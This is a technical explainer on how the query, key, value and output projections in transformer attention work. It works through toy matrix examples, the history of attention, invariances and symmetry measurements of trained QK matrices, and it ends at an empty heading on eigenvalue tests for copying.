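# Query, key and value projections in transformer attention, and the relations between words they let a model learn

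## Background: word vectors and the attention computation

A transformer is a neural network that represents text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and combines information across them through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for large language models. Attention uses matrices of learned numbers, including the query, key and value projections. According to a popular account, the query and key projections hold the relations between words, such as which noun a pronoun refers to or which subject a verb agrees with, while the value projection holds what the words mean. Testing that account against trained models requires some vocabulary and one formula.

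### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, and a rare one is split into several. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned vector (512 numbers in the original transformer) that the model uses wherever the token occurs. The embedding is the same in every sentence, even when the word's meaning changes. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", then change "tired" to "wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, and one fixed vector for "it" cannot express both.

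The model keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A later layer can cancel what is there only by adding its negative.

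Layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions, and a feedforward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual depth at 12 to 96 such pairs, sometimes more. After the last pair, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into one number per vocabulary token, and the model turns these numbers into a probability for each token that might come next. The first and longest phase of training adjusts all the matrices to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

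A model trained this way must not have access to the token it is predicting, so a causal mask hides all later tokens from each position. The vector for a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. In the chicken example, the model therefore computes the vector for "it" without using "tired" or "wide", and Jurafsky and Martin suggest that this vector may carry something of both the chicken and the road.

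The model compares vectors by their dot product to determine which earlier tokens matter. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (3, 1) = 3 + 2 = 5. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. It is a loose measure of similarity because it also depends on length, so doubling one vector doubles the result.

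The simplest form of attention would take dot products between the residual stream vectors themselves and use them to weight an average of the current and earlier vectors. Jurafsky and Martin use this version as a teaching step. A vector is usually more similar to itself than to any other, so each token would mostly attend to itself. Attention also has to link a pronoun to its noun, and there is no particular reason their vectors should be similar. The query and key projections let the model compare tokens on something other than overall similarity.

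### The attention formula

An attention layer contains several attention heads, eight in the original transformer, which run side by side. Each has its own matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$, as a column. One head adds this to the stream at that position:

$$
\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad
a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad
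s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}
$$

The computation starts with the three projections. Multiplying $x$ by $W_Q$ gives the token's query, multiplying it by $W_K$ gives its key, and multiplying it by $W_V$ gives its value. The same three matrices are used for every token, whatever its position. In the original transformer, $x$ has 512 entries while queries, keys and values have 64, so each projection discards information. For example, $x$ can change in at least 448 independent directions without affecting the query.

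The head then computes a score for each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key (the head dimension). Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by noting that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, the dot product's typical size is about 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ reduces it to about 1.

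The size of the scores matters because of the softmax, the function in the middle of the formula. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the head did not scale the scores first, they would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first token would get 99.97 percent of the weight. When one token gets nearly all the weight, a small change to a score hardly changes the weights, so training gets almost no signal about which way to adjust the matrices. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products did worse in large dimensions.

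Adding the same amount to every score for one query leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, so the same query and key can produce a weight near one in one sentence and near zero in another. Programs apply the causal mask by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into a weight of exactly zero. The formula gets the same effect by stopping its sums at $i$.

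The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum still has 64 entries, so the output projection $W_O$ turns it into a vector of 512 entries that the layer can add to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues described this last step as joining the results of all eight heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and summing the outputs, so one can study each head separately. They also showed that a head's four matrices affect its output only through two products, the QK matrix $W_Q^T W_K$, which determines the scores, and the OV matrix $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes to the residual stream.

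The mask is the only part of the formula that depends on word order, so the original transformer added a position vector to each embedding.

### Where queries, keys and values came from

Attention was used in translation before query, key and value projections were introduced. Translation networks around 2014 encoded a source sentence of any length as one vector of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept one vector $h_j$ for each source word instead. For each word of the translation, a small feedforward network scored every $h_j$ against the current state of the translating network. A softmax turned the scores into weights, and the translating network received the weighted sum of the $h_j$. On English to French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the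 BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75. The same vector $h_j$ was used to compute the score and, unchanged, in the weighted sum.

The separation came from memory networks, which answer questions by looking things up in a store of sentences or facts. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) described a model with one learned matrix for the question, a second for matching stored sentences against it, and a third for what the memory returns. These are close to the transformer's query, key and value projections. But in most of their experiments, they shared matrices to make training easier: the question matrix was the same as the first matching matrix, and each layer's output matrix was also the next layer's matching matrix. The matrices also worked directly on the words of the stored sentences, whereas a transformer's projections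 work on vectors that earlier layers have altered.

Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, made the distinction between keys and values explicit. From a database entry recording that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, they built a key from the film and the relation "directed by", and used the director as the value. For ordinary text, one of their schemes used a window of several words as the key and only the word at its centre as the value. Accuracy on questions about films was 93.9 percent with the database and 76.2 percent with Wikipedia articles, compared with 78.5 and 69.9 percent for a memory network without this split. The same matrix embedded questions, keys and values, so keys and values differed only in which words the designers assigned to each by hand. Of the systems described here, only this one roughly fits the popular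 account, in which the key holds the relation and the value holds the answer, though its key also names the film.

In *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to next-word prediction. They argued that a single output vector was used for too many things: predicting the next word, letting later words find it, and holding content for them. Splitting the vector into a key and a value lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts) from 82.0 to 78.2 on Wikipedia text, and adding a third part used only for prediction lowered it to 75.8. However, the model attended mostly to the last five positions, and a much simpler network that joined the three previous output vectors reached 75.9.

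Vaswani and colleagues replaced the hand-picked contents and the fixed slices with learned projections, separate for every head. In the layers that relate a text to itself, all three projections apply to the same vectors. They said they used several heads because these can draw on different subspaces at different positions, whereas a single head would have to average them. They did not propose using one projection for relations and another for meaning.

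### The library analogy

Teachers often explain attention as a visit to a library. A reader arrives with a request (the query), compares it with the labels on the books' spines (the keys) and takes home the books' contents (the values). The analogy works well for remembering the order of operations. The lecture slides *Lecture Transformer Architecture revise 1* (2026) use a similar one but warn that attention is a lookup table "only in spirit", because the keys and values are continuous vectors that the model computes anew for each text.

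The library analogy is more seriously misleading about where the labels come from. People write a library's labels to describe the books, whereas the matrices in a transformer start as random numbers and training adjusts them to improve next-token prediction. "Query" and "key" are names for positions in the attention formula, not roles that someone assigned. A token's key and value are also computed from the same vector, and nothing in the formula prevents $W_K$ from encoding a word's meaning or $W_V$ from encoding its grammatical role. Finding out what each matrix does encode requires examining trained models.

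Another, smaller mismatch is that a library visit can end with one book or none, while a head returns a blend of the values at every position the mask leaves visible. Because the attention weights must sum to one, they are spread over those positions even when no key matches the query well.

### Features and causal interventions

Researchers who examine trained models often describe the models' vectors in terms of features, which are directions that stand for something recognisable, such as "first name" or "plural". The further a vector extends in a feature's direction, the more of that feature it contains. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) relies on two hypotheses: that models represent concepts as directions, and that they fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of 512 dimensions can hold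 only 512 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more that are almost perpendicular. Using almost perpendicular directions causes some interference between features, and an individual entry of the vector then need not mean anything by itself.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover such features. Its first half turns a model's vector into a much longer list of feature strengths and sets negative ones to zero. Its second half rebuilds the vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength, so that only a few features are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Among the features they found was one for the Golden Gate Bridge that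 also responded to pictures of it. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variance, and about 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that an inactive feature does not show that the information is missing, because a specialised feature can absorb part of a general one.

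A model may contain a feature without using it, and researchers usually test for use with a causal intervention. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Researchers run it again on "The key to the cabinet", copy the output of a single head from this second run into the first, and check whether "are" becomes less likely. They can also replace the head's output with zeros, an average or noise, as described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The result depends on the state of the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared copying a head's altered output into a normal run with copying its normal output into an altered run. For one task in GPT-2 medium, in which the model must name the right one of two people, the correlation between the two procedures' rankings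 of the heads was only 0.15. The smaller GPT-2 has backup heads for the same task, which look unimportant until researchers disable the heads they stand in for. An intervention can also make an unused route look important. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using before the edit.

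## The query and key projections: how a head scores a pair of words

If attention scored two tokens by the dot product of their residual stream vectors, it would fail even on a three-word sentence. Take an invented model whose vectors have four entries, standing for noun, verb, canine and feline, and give it "dogs chase cats":

$$
\text{dogs} = (1,0,1,0), \qquad \text{chase} = (0,1,0,0), \qquad \text{cats} = (1,0,0,1)
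$$

Real vectors are much longer and their entries are seldom this tidy, but the arithmetic is the same. At "chase", the model needs information about "dogs", because what comes next depends on who is chasing. But "dogs" and "chase" have no feature in common, so their dot product is 0, while the dot product of "chase" with itself is 1. The softmax at "chase" therefore puts 73 percent of the weight on "chase" itself and only 27 percent on "dogs". "Dogs" and "cats" have a dot product of 1 because both are nouns, although this sentence relates them only through the verb.

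The plain dot product gives similar vectors high scores, and it is also symmetric. Since $x \cdot y = y \cdot x$, the score from "chase" to "dogs" must equal the score from "dogs" to "chase", but being the subject of a verb is not a symmetric relation.

Similarity can be enough to suggest which sense of a word is meant. Mehta (2025), in *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection*, uses a small table of invented counts of how often words occur together. In "river bank flooded", weights from the table give 57 percent of the attention of "bank" to "river" and 43 percent to "flooded", which favours the riverside sense over the financial one. But the count for "bank" and "loan" is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that "bank" is the subject in "the bank approved the loan". Mehta extends the method to include direction by deriving separate query and key projections.

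A single learned matrix, applied to both tokens, would let a head compare them on selected features, but the scores would be symmetric. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) introduces two matrices because relations between words usually aren't symmetric. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) points out that a single matrix would also prevent a token's score for itself from being negative, because that score would be the squared length of the token's projected vector.

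Both drawbacks appear in the example. Suppose $W_Q = W_K = (4,1,0,0)$. "Chase" now scores "dogs" 4 and itself 1, as desired. But "dogs" also scores "chase" 4, and every noun scores every noun, itself included, 16, so a head meant to link verbs to nouns mostly links nouns to nouns. Other numbers would not entirely prevent high self-scores. The dot product of two projected vectors is never larger than the squared length of the longer one, so in any pair at least one token scores itself at least as high as it scores the other. Some researchers have still trained models with $W_Q = W_K$.

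### Separate matrices for the two sides

Now let the matrices differ, with $W_Q = (0,4,0,0)$ and $W_K = (1,0,0,0)$. Each has a single row, so the head dimension is 1, queries and keys are single numbers, and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ changes nothing. The query is 4 for "chase" and 0 for the nouns. The key is 1 for the nouns and 0 for "chase". "Chase" therefore scores "dogs" $4 \times 1 = 4$ and itself $4 \times 0 = 0$. The causal mask hides "cats" from "chase", which leaves two scores for the softmax:

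$$
\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{55.6} = 0.982, \qquad \frac{e^0}{e^4 + e^0} = 0.018
$$

In the other direction, "dogs" scores "chase" $0 \times 0 = 0$. The table compares the three ways of scoring, leaving the mask aside.

| Score | Plain dot product | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chase" gives "dogs" | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "dogs" gives "chase" | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| "chase" gives itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
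| "cats" gives "dogs" | 1 | 16 | 0 |

The asymmetry matters even in a model where a mask stops words from attending to later ones, because the same matrices apply at every position. The mask stops "dogs" from attending to "chase", but "cats" comes after "chase" and can attend to it. With the shared matrix, "cats" scores "chase" 4 because "chase" scores nouns 4. With separate matrices, the head can link verbs to earlier nouns without linking nouns to earlier verbs. In this head the query for "cats" is 0, so all its scores are 0, and the softmax gives each of the three words a third of the weight.

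The example also makes the head look more capable than it is. The head finds earlier nouns, and in "dogs chase cats" the only noun before the verb is the subject. Its key is 1 for every noun, so in "the dogs near the cats bark" it would give "dogs" and "cats" the same score. To pick out subjects in general, a head needs vectors that carry more than part of speech, such as information about position or about grammatical role that earlier layers have added.

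### One matrix for each pair of tokens

A little algebra removes the query and the key from the score. A dot product $a \cdot b$ is the matrix product $a^T b$, so for a token with vector $x$ attending to a token with vector $y$, the score before scaling is

$$
(W_Q x) \cdot (W_K y) = (W_Q x)^T (W_K y) = x^T W_Q^T W_K\, y
$$

This form, which Elhage and colleagues use, gives the score directly from the two residual stream vectors and the QK matrix. In the example that matrix is

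$$
W_Q^T W_K =
\begin{pmatrix}
0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
4 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0
\end{pmatrix}
$$

Rows belong to the attending token and columns to the token it attends to, both in the order noun, verb, canine, feline. The single 4, in the verb row and the noun column, adds 4 to the score when the attending token is a verb and the other token is a noun. In general the score is a sum over all pairs of entries:

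$$
x^T M y = \sum_{a,b} M_{ab}\, x_a\, y_b
$$

Mathematicians call such a function a bilinear form because it is linear in each of its two vectors when the other stays fixed. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) treats the QK matrix as a learned replacement for the ordinary dot product, which is the special case where $M$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

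Changing the matrix's entries produces different heads. A matrix with ones only at canine–canine and feline–feline compares animals by species and ignores part of speech. Making those entries negative lowers the score of a token that shares the attending token's species. A 3 in the canine row and feline column makes dog words attend to cat words but not the reverse. If every vector also had a fifth entry that was always 1, the row for that entry could raise the score of nouns for every attending token. Many models get the same effect by adding a learned constant to the query.

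Because the score is linear in the key's features, the score of "dogs" as a key is the score for being a noun plus the score for being canine, and no choice of $M$ can add a bonus for the combination. For that, an earlier layer would have to write a separate "canine noun" feature. The softmax partly compensates, because adding to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to other tokens. If being a noun and being canine each add 2, a token with one of these features gets about 7 times the weight of a token with neither, and a token with both gets about 55 times.

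The bilinear form also helps us interpret a head. For a given attending token with vector $x$, the head scores every other token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with $M^T x$, which therefore contains everything about the attending token that affects the scores. For "chase", this vector is $(4,0,0,0)$, which amounts to "noun". In *Reframing Attention*, McCormick calls this vector the pattern that a head is looking for, and compares such patterns with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary in BERT-base, a language model from 2018. For one head in the first layer and the word "happy", the nearest embeddings were "make", "making", "made", "makes" and "people". This fits phrases like "make people happy", in which the head matches "happy" with a word that has little resemblance to it. This is a single example, and McCormick did not check how the head behaves on actual sentences.

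### Rank: how much a head can compare

In models of around seven or eight billion parameters, the residual stream is often 4,096 entries wide and the head dimension is 128. The QK matrix then has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. The head learns $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which each have 128 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about a million numbers in total. Their product determines every entry of the QK matrix, so the entries are not learned independently.

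Writing $u_r$ for the $r$-th row of $W_Q$ and $v_r$ for the $r$-th row of $W_K$, the score is

$$
x^T W_Q^T W_K\, y = \sum_{r=1}^{128} (u_r \cdot x)(v_r \cdot y)
$$

Each term measures the attending token along one direction, measures the other token along another, and multiplies the results. A matrix built from 128 such terms has rank at most 128, so at least 3,968 of the 4,096 independent directions in which $x$ can vary have no effect on the head's scores. The same is true of $y$.

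The head in the example has only one term, so its rank is 1. It ranks the other tokens by the same quantity, $v_1 \cdot y$, for every attending token. The attending token's own vector can strengthen, weaken or reverse this preference, but cannot otherwise change the order. A rank-1 head that makes verbs attend to nouns cannot also make dog words attend to cat words while leaving the first preference unchanged. That requires a second row in each matrix, such as $(0,0,3,0)$ in $W_Q$ and $(0,0,0,1)$ in $W_K$. With 128 rows, the order can depend on the attending token's vector in 128 independent ways.

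A single 128-dimensional head cannot compute the plain dot product of two residual stream vectors, because that requires a matrix of rank 4,096. Each head compares tokens using only a small part of what their vectors contain. Thirty-two such heads have 4,096 dimensions in total, but each applies its own softmax, so their scores never combine into one full comparison.

Despite this limit, a head can learn more than 128 facts about words, because a direction for "verb" applies to every verb in the vocabulary, and one term can match thousands of verbs with thousands of nouns. A head can also fit more than 128 features into its 128 dimensions if their directions are almost perpendicular, but these features interfere with one another, so some pairs of tokens score higher or lower than their features warrant.

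Multiplying out the QK matrix is useful for analysis, but Elhage and colleagues warn that running a model this way would be very inefficient. At these sizes, computing $M^T x$ for one token takes about 16 times as many multiplications as computing its query and key. Each score then takes 4,096 multiplications instead of 128.

### Only the product has a fixed meaning

The size and sign of a query have meaning only in relation to the keys, so the numbers 4 and 1 in the example could have been different without changing the head's scores. If $W_Q$ were $(0,1,0,0)$ and $W_K$ were $(4,0,0,0)$, the query for "chase" would be 1 and the key for "dogs" would be 4, and the score would still be 4. It would also be 4 if the query and key were both $-2$.

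With a larger head dimension there is much more freedom. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as the head dimension. Replace $W_Q$ by $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-T} W_K$, where $A^{-T}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$. Then

$$
(A W_Q)^T (A^{-T} W_K) = W_Q^T A^T A^{-T} W_K = W_Q^T W_K
$$

All scores stay the same, and so does everything the model computes from them. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states the same result for models that add learned constants to queries and keys, provided the constants change in the same way as the matrices. For a head dimension of 128, $A$ contains 16,384 numbers that could be changed after training without affecting the model's predictions.

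Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that there is no other freedom on the query and key side of a head. If two attention layers compute the same function for every input, one can turn the first into the second by reordering its heads, applying a matrix like $A$ to the queries and keys of each head, and making a similar change to that head's value and output matrices. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same QK matrix. Matrices with random entries meet these conditions with probability one.

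This limits what we can say $W_Q$ or $W_K$ "contains". In a head without rotary position encoding, the third entry of a query has no fixed meaning, such as gender or number, because a different $A$ would mix it with the other entries. Similarity between queries is also arbitrary. If the queries for "chase" and "eat" point in different directions, one choice of $A$ makes them nearly parallel and another makes them perpendicular, without changing the model's output. Lists of which words have similar queries therefore partly reflect accidents of training.

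Some properties of the head stay the same under this change. If $W_Q$ maps a direction of the residual stream to zero, so does $A W_Q$. The QK matrix determines which parts of the stream a head reads on the query side, which parts it reads on the key side, and how strongly it matches one with the other.

DeepSeek-V2, a language model that McCormick discusses, uses this regrouping in practice. It compresses each token's vector to 512 numbers, and each head has another matrix that turns these numbers into a key. Because the score depends only on the product of this matrix and $W_Q$, the model can merge the two after training. It then compares the resulting queries directly with the compressed vectors, so it no longer needs to compute the keys when it runs.

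The freedom to choose $A$ is smaller in models with rotary position encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, by an angle that depends on the token's position. $A$ has to leave these rotations undisturbed, so it can only rotate and scale each pair separately, as Tran and colleagues prove. For a head dimension of 128, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make a model's numbers easier to store at low precision, leaves the queries and keys unchanged because it finds so little freedom there. In models with rotary encoding, it does make sense to ask what a particular pair of entries does, though the two entries within the pair are still interchangeable. Adding position vectors to the embeddings, as in the original transformer, does not reduce the freedom to choose $A$.

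### How symmetric trained QK matrices are

Separate projections allow one-way scoring, but training could still produce a nearly symmetric QK matrix. Saponati and colleagues measured this symmetry in dozens of published models, comparing decoder-only with encoder-only models. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, use a causal mask and learn by predicting the next token. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, have no causal mask and learn by filling in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides.

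Any square matrix $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part $M_s = \tfrac12(M + M^T)$, which contributes equally to the scores in both directions, and a skew-symmetric part $M_n = \tfrac12(M - M^T)$, which contributes opposite amounts. In the example, the entry of 4 splits into 2 and 2. For "chase" attending to "dogs" the parts add up to 4, and for "dogs" attending to "chase" they cancel. The symmetry score compares their sizes:

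$$
s = \frac{\|M_s\|^2 - \|M_n\|^2}{\|M\|^2}
$$

Here $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A symmetric matrix scores 1 and a skew-symmetric one $-1$. (Saponati and colleagues print an extra factor of 2, which does not fit the range of $-1$ to 1 that they give. The ordering of the models is the same either way.)

Despite its name, their directionality score compares the unusually long rows of the QK matrix with its unusually long columns. It subtracts the summed lengths of those columns from the summed lengths of those rows, then divides by the total. A negative score means that the long columns dominate, so a few entries of the vector being attended to have a large influence on the attention scores.

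The example head scores 0 on both measures, even though its relation runs only one way. This is because its matrix has symmetric and skew-symmetric parts of equal size, and one long row and one equally long column. A large random matrix also scores about 0 on both. A symmetry score near 0 therefore rules out a mostly symmetric matrix, but it does not show that the head has learned one-way relations.

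These are some of the results, each the median over a model's layers:

| Model | Kind | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder-only | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder-only | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder-only | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny | encoder-only | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 | decoder-only | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-13B | decoder-only | 0.17 | −0.15 |
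| Mistral-7B | decoder-only | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | decoder-only | 0.03 | −0.17 |

Encoder-only models are more symmetric on the whole, and the older BERT models are far more symmetric than any decoder-only model, but ModernBERT, from 2024, has nearly the same symmetry score as LLaMA2-13B. The difference in directionality is less consistent across models than Saponati and colleagues say. BERT-tiny has the most negative score of any model they list, and two rows labeled LLaMA3-8B have scores of −0.65 and 0.01. The directionality score also depends on the coordinates used. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change what the model does. Such a rotation would leave the symmetry score the same but could change which columns are long.

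The symmetry scores also describe whole layers, because Saponati and colleagues added up the QK matrices of all the heads in a layer before measuring. If one head makes verbs attend to nouns with a score of 4 and another makes nouns attend to verbs with a score of 4, the sum is symmetric, although neither head is. BERT could therefore have high symmetry scores even if many of its heads are one-way.

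Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. If attending from token $i$ to token $j$ would improve a prediction at $i$, training changes the QK matrix by roughly a multiple of $x_i x_j^T$, the matrix of all products of an entry of $x_i$ with an entry of $x_j$. When a model can use text on both sides, the same pair of tokens can also contribute a multiple of $x_j x_i^T$. These matrices are transposes of each other, so their sum is roughly symmetric if the multiples are about equal. Under a causal mask, only the later token can attend to the earlier one, so the pair contributes only one of the two terms.

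The explanation is plausible, but the proofs depend on strong assumptions. The symmetry result assumes that the two multiples have the same sign and similar size, and that both tokens of a pair are among those the model has to fill in. Saponati and colleagues estimate that the second condition holds for only about a quarter of the updates when 15 to 30 percent of the tokens are blanked out. The derivation also treats the position that makes a prediction as if it already held the predicted token, whereas GPT-2 predicts from the position before, and BERT usually from a placeholder. The proof about long columns assumes that most tokens serve as context more often than they are predicted. Every pair has one token in each role, so the two totals are equal across a text, and a minority of tokens must be predicted more often than they serve as context.

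Stronger evidence comes from models that Saponati and colleagues trained. The published models differ in age, size and design as well as in training objective. LLaMA2-70B, for example, scores 0.02 on symmetry, while the 7B and 13B versions score 0.12 and 0.17, and only the 70B version shares key projections between heads. To isolate the objective, Saponati and colleagues trained the same 12-layer design both to fill in blanks and to predict the next token. Both versions started with scores near zero. The fill-in-the-blank version became more symmetric, especially in its later layers. The next-token version developed longer columns, and its middle layers became strongly skew-symmetric, so a pair of tokens that scored high in one direction tended to score low in the other. The symmetry difference appeared on all three datasets (Wikipedia, the general web collection Red Pajama and the online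 comments in Jigsaw).

*The underlying structures of self-attention* then tests whether encoder-only models learn faster if they start out symmetric. In every layer, $W_K$ started with the same random values as $W_Q$, and the two matrices could then change independently during training. With 4 layers, the symmetric start lowered the final loss (the prediction error that training minimises) from 0.984 to 0.812 on Wikipedia and from 1.106 to 0.907 on Red Pajama. These models reached the ordinary models' final loss early, saving 73 percent of the training on Wikipedia and 69 percent on Red Pajama. With 12 layers, the savings fell to 20 and 35 percent, and there was no saving on Jigsaw, where the final loss was slightly worse (1.430 against 1.419). A 2025 web summary with the same title adds a 24-layer model on Red Pajama, where the loss fell from 0.209 to 0.189. The saving for that model is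 given as 34 percent in the summary's table but 44 percent in its text.

The matrices started out symmetric, but their symmetry scores fell during training, though they ended higher than those of models with an ordinary initialization. Training therefore made the query and key projections less alike, even where symmetry helped at the start and the model could attend in both directions.

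## The value and output projections: what a head passes on

In "dogs chase cats", the head from the worked example puts 98 percent of the attention from "chase" on "dogs" because "dogs" is a noun. Every noun has the same key in this head, so the information about which noun it is has to come through the value.

Suppose the value projection reads only the canine and feline entries:

$$
W_V =
\begin{pmatrix}
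0 & 0 & 1 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 1
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The values are then $(1,0)$ for "dogs", $(0,1)$ for "cats" and $(0,0)$ for "chase". They have two entries while the queries and keys have one, which causes no difficulty because the head never compares a value with a key. The weighted sum at "chase" is

$$
0.982\,(1,0) + 0.018\,(0,0) = (0.982,\ 0) \approx (0.98,\ 0)
$$

So "chase" receives the information that its subject is canine, although the key encoded only that the subject is a noun. In "cats chase dogs", the attention weights at "chase" would be the same, but "chase" would receive $(0, 0.98)$.

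The output projection determines which entries these two numbers are added to. If $W_O$ added them to the canine and feline entries of "chase", later layers could not distinguish a verb with a canine subject from a verb that is itself about dogs, such as "bark". We can therefore give every vector two more entries, initially zero, for "canine subject" and "feline subject", and have $W_O$ add the numbers to those. The vector for "chase" becomes $(0,1,0,0,0.98,0)$. The OV matrix $W_O W_V$ now has 36 entries, only two of them nonzero. One copies "canine" at the attended word to "canine subject" at the attending word, and the other does the same for "feline".

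As with queries and keys, the head's output depends on the two matrices only through their product, $W_O W_V$. Replacing $W_V$ with $B W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O B^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $B$, changes the values but not the head's output. Rotary position encoding does not restrict the choice of $B$, because it rotates queries and keys but not values.

The OV matrix also has low rank. With a head dimension of 128, a head can read at most 128 independent directions of the attended word's vector and write to at most 128 independent directions of the attending word's vector. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the OV matrices of heads that attend to the previous token and finds that they use non-overlapping subspaces. Heads that attend to the same token can therefore move different information.

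### Holding the attention weights fixed

Written with the OV matrix, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$
\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j
$$

If the attention weights $a_{ij}$ stay fixed, the head's output is linear in the vectors $x_j$. Doubling the canine entry of "dogs" doubles what "chase" receives from that entry, and the effects of two changes add up. The attention weights make the head nonlinear, because they are computed by taking products of two vectors and then applying the softmax.

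Elhage and colleagues describe this as running a model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second uses those weights regardless of the input. In their small models, which have no feedforward layers, the second run computes a linear function of the input tokens (they ignore the rescaling of vectors between layers). In a full model, the feedforward layers are still nonlinear, but each head's output is a linear function of its input.

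Researchers can therefore study the two halves of a head one at a time. For a given attention weight, the contribution of "dogs" depends only on its own vector and the OV matrix. This separation applies only within a single head, because what a head adds to the residual stream can change the queries and keys of later layers. Training also adjusts all four matrices together.

### Tables from token to token

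In a model with one attention layer and no feedforward layers, a head reads the embeddings directly and its output goes straight to the final matrix. Elhage and colleagues could therefore write out both halves of each head in terms of actual tokens. Let $W_E$ be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings, and $W_U$ the final matrix, whose outputs, one per vocabulary token, are the logits. The two tables are

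$$
W_E^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E
$$

The QK table gives the score between every pair of tokens, with position left out. The OV table gives how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

Together, the QK and OV tables describe patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams: an earlier token, the current token and the next one. One head had learned that when "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", a likely next token is "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Most heads, though, used much of their capacity for copying. In their OV tables, attending to a token raises that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Their QK tables restrict this to places where the copied token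 would plausibly come next.

Some of the copying depended on how the text was split into tokens. "Ralph" with a space before it was a single token, but without the space, as at the start of a paragraph, it was split into "R" and "alph". Certain heads attended from "R" back to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

### The eigenvalue test for copying

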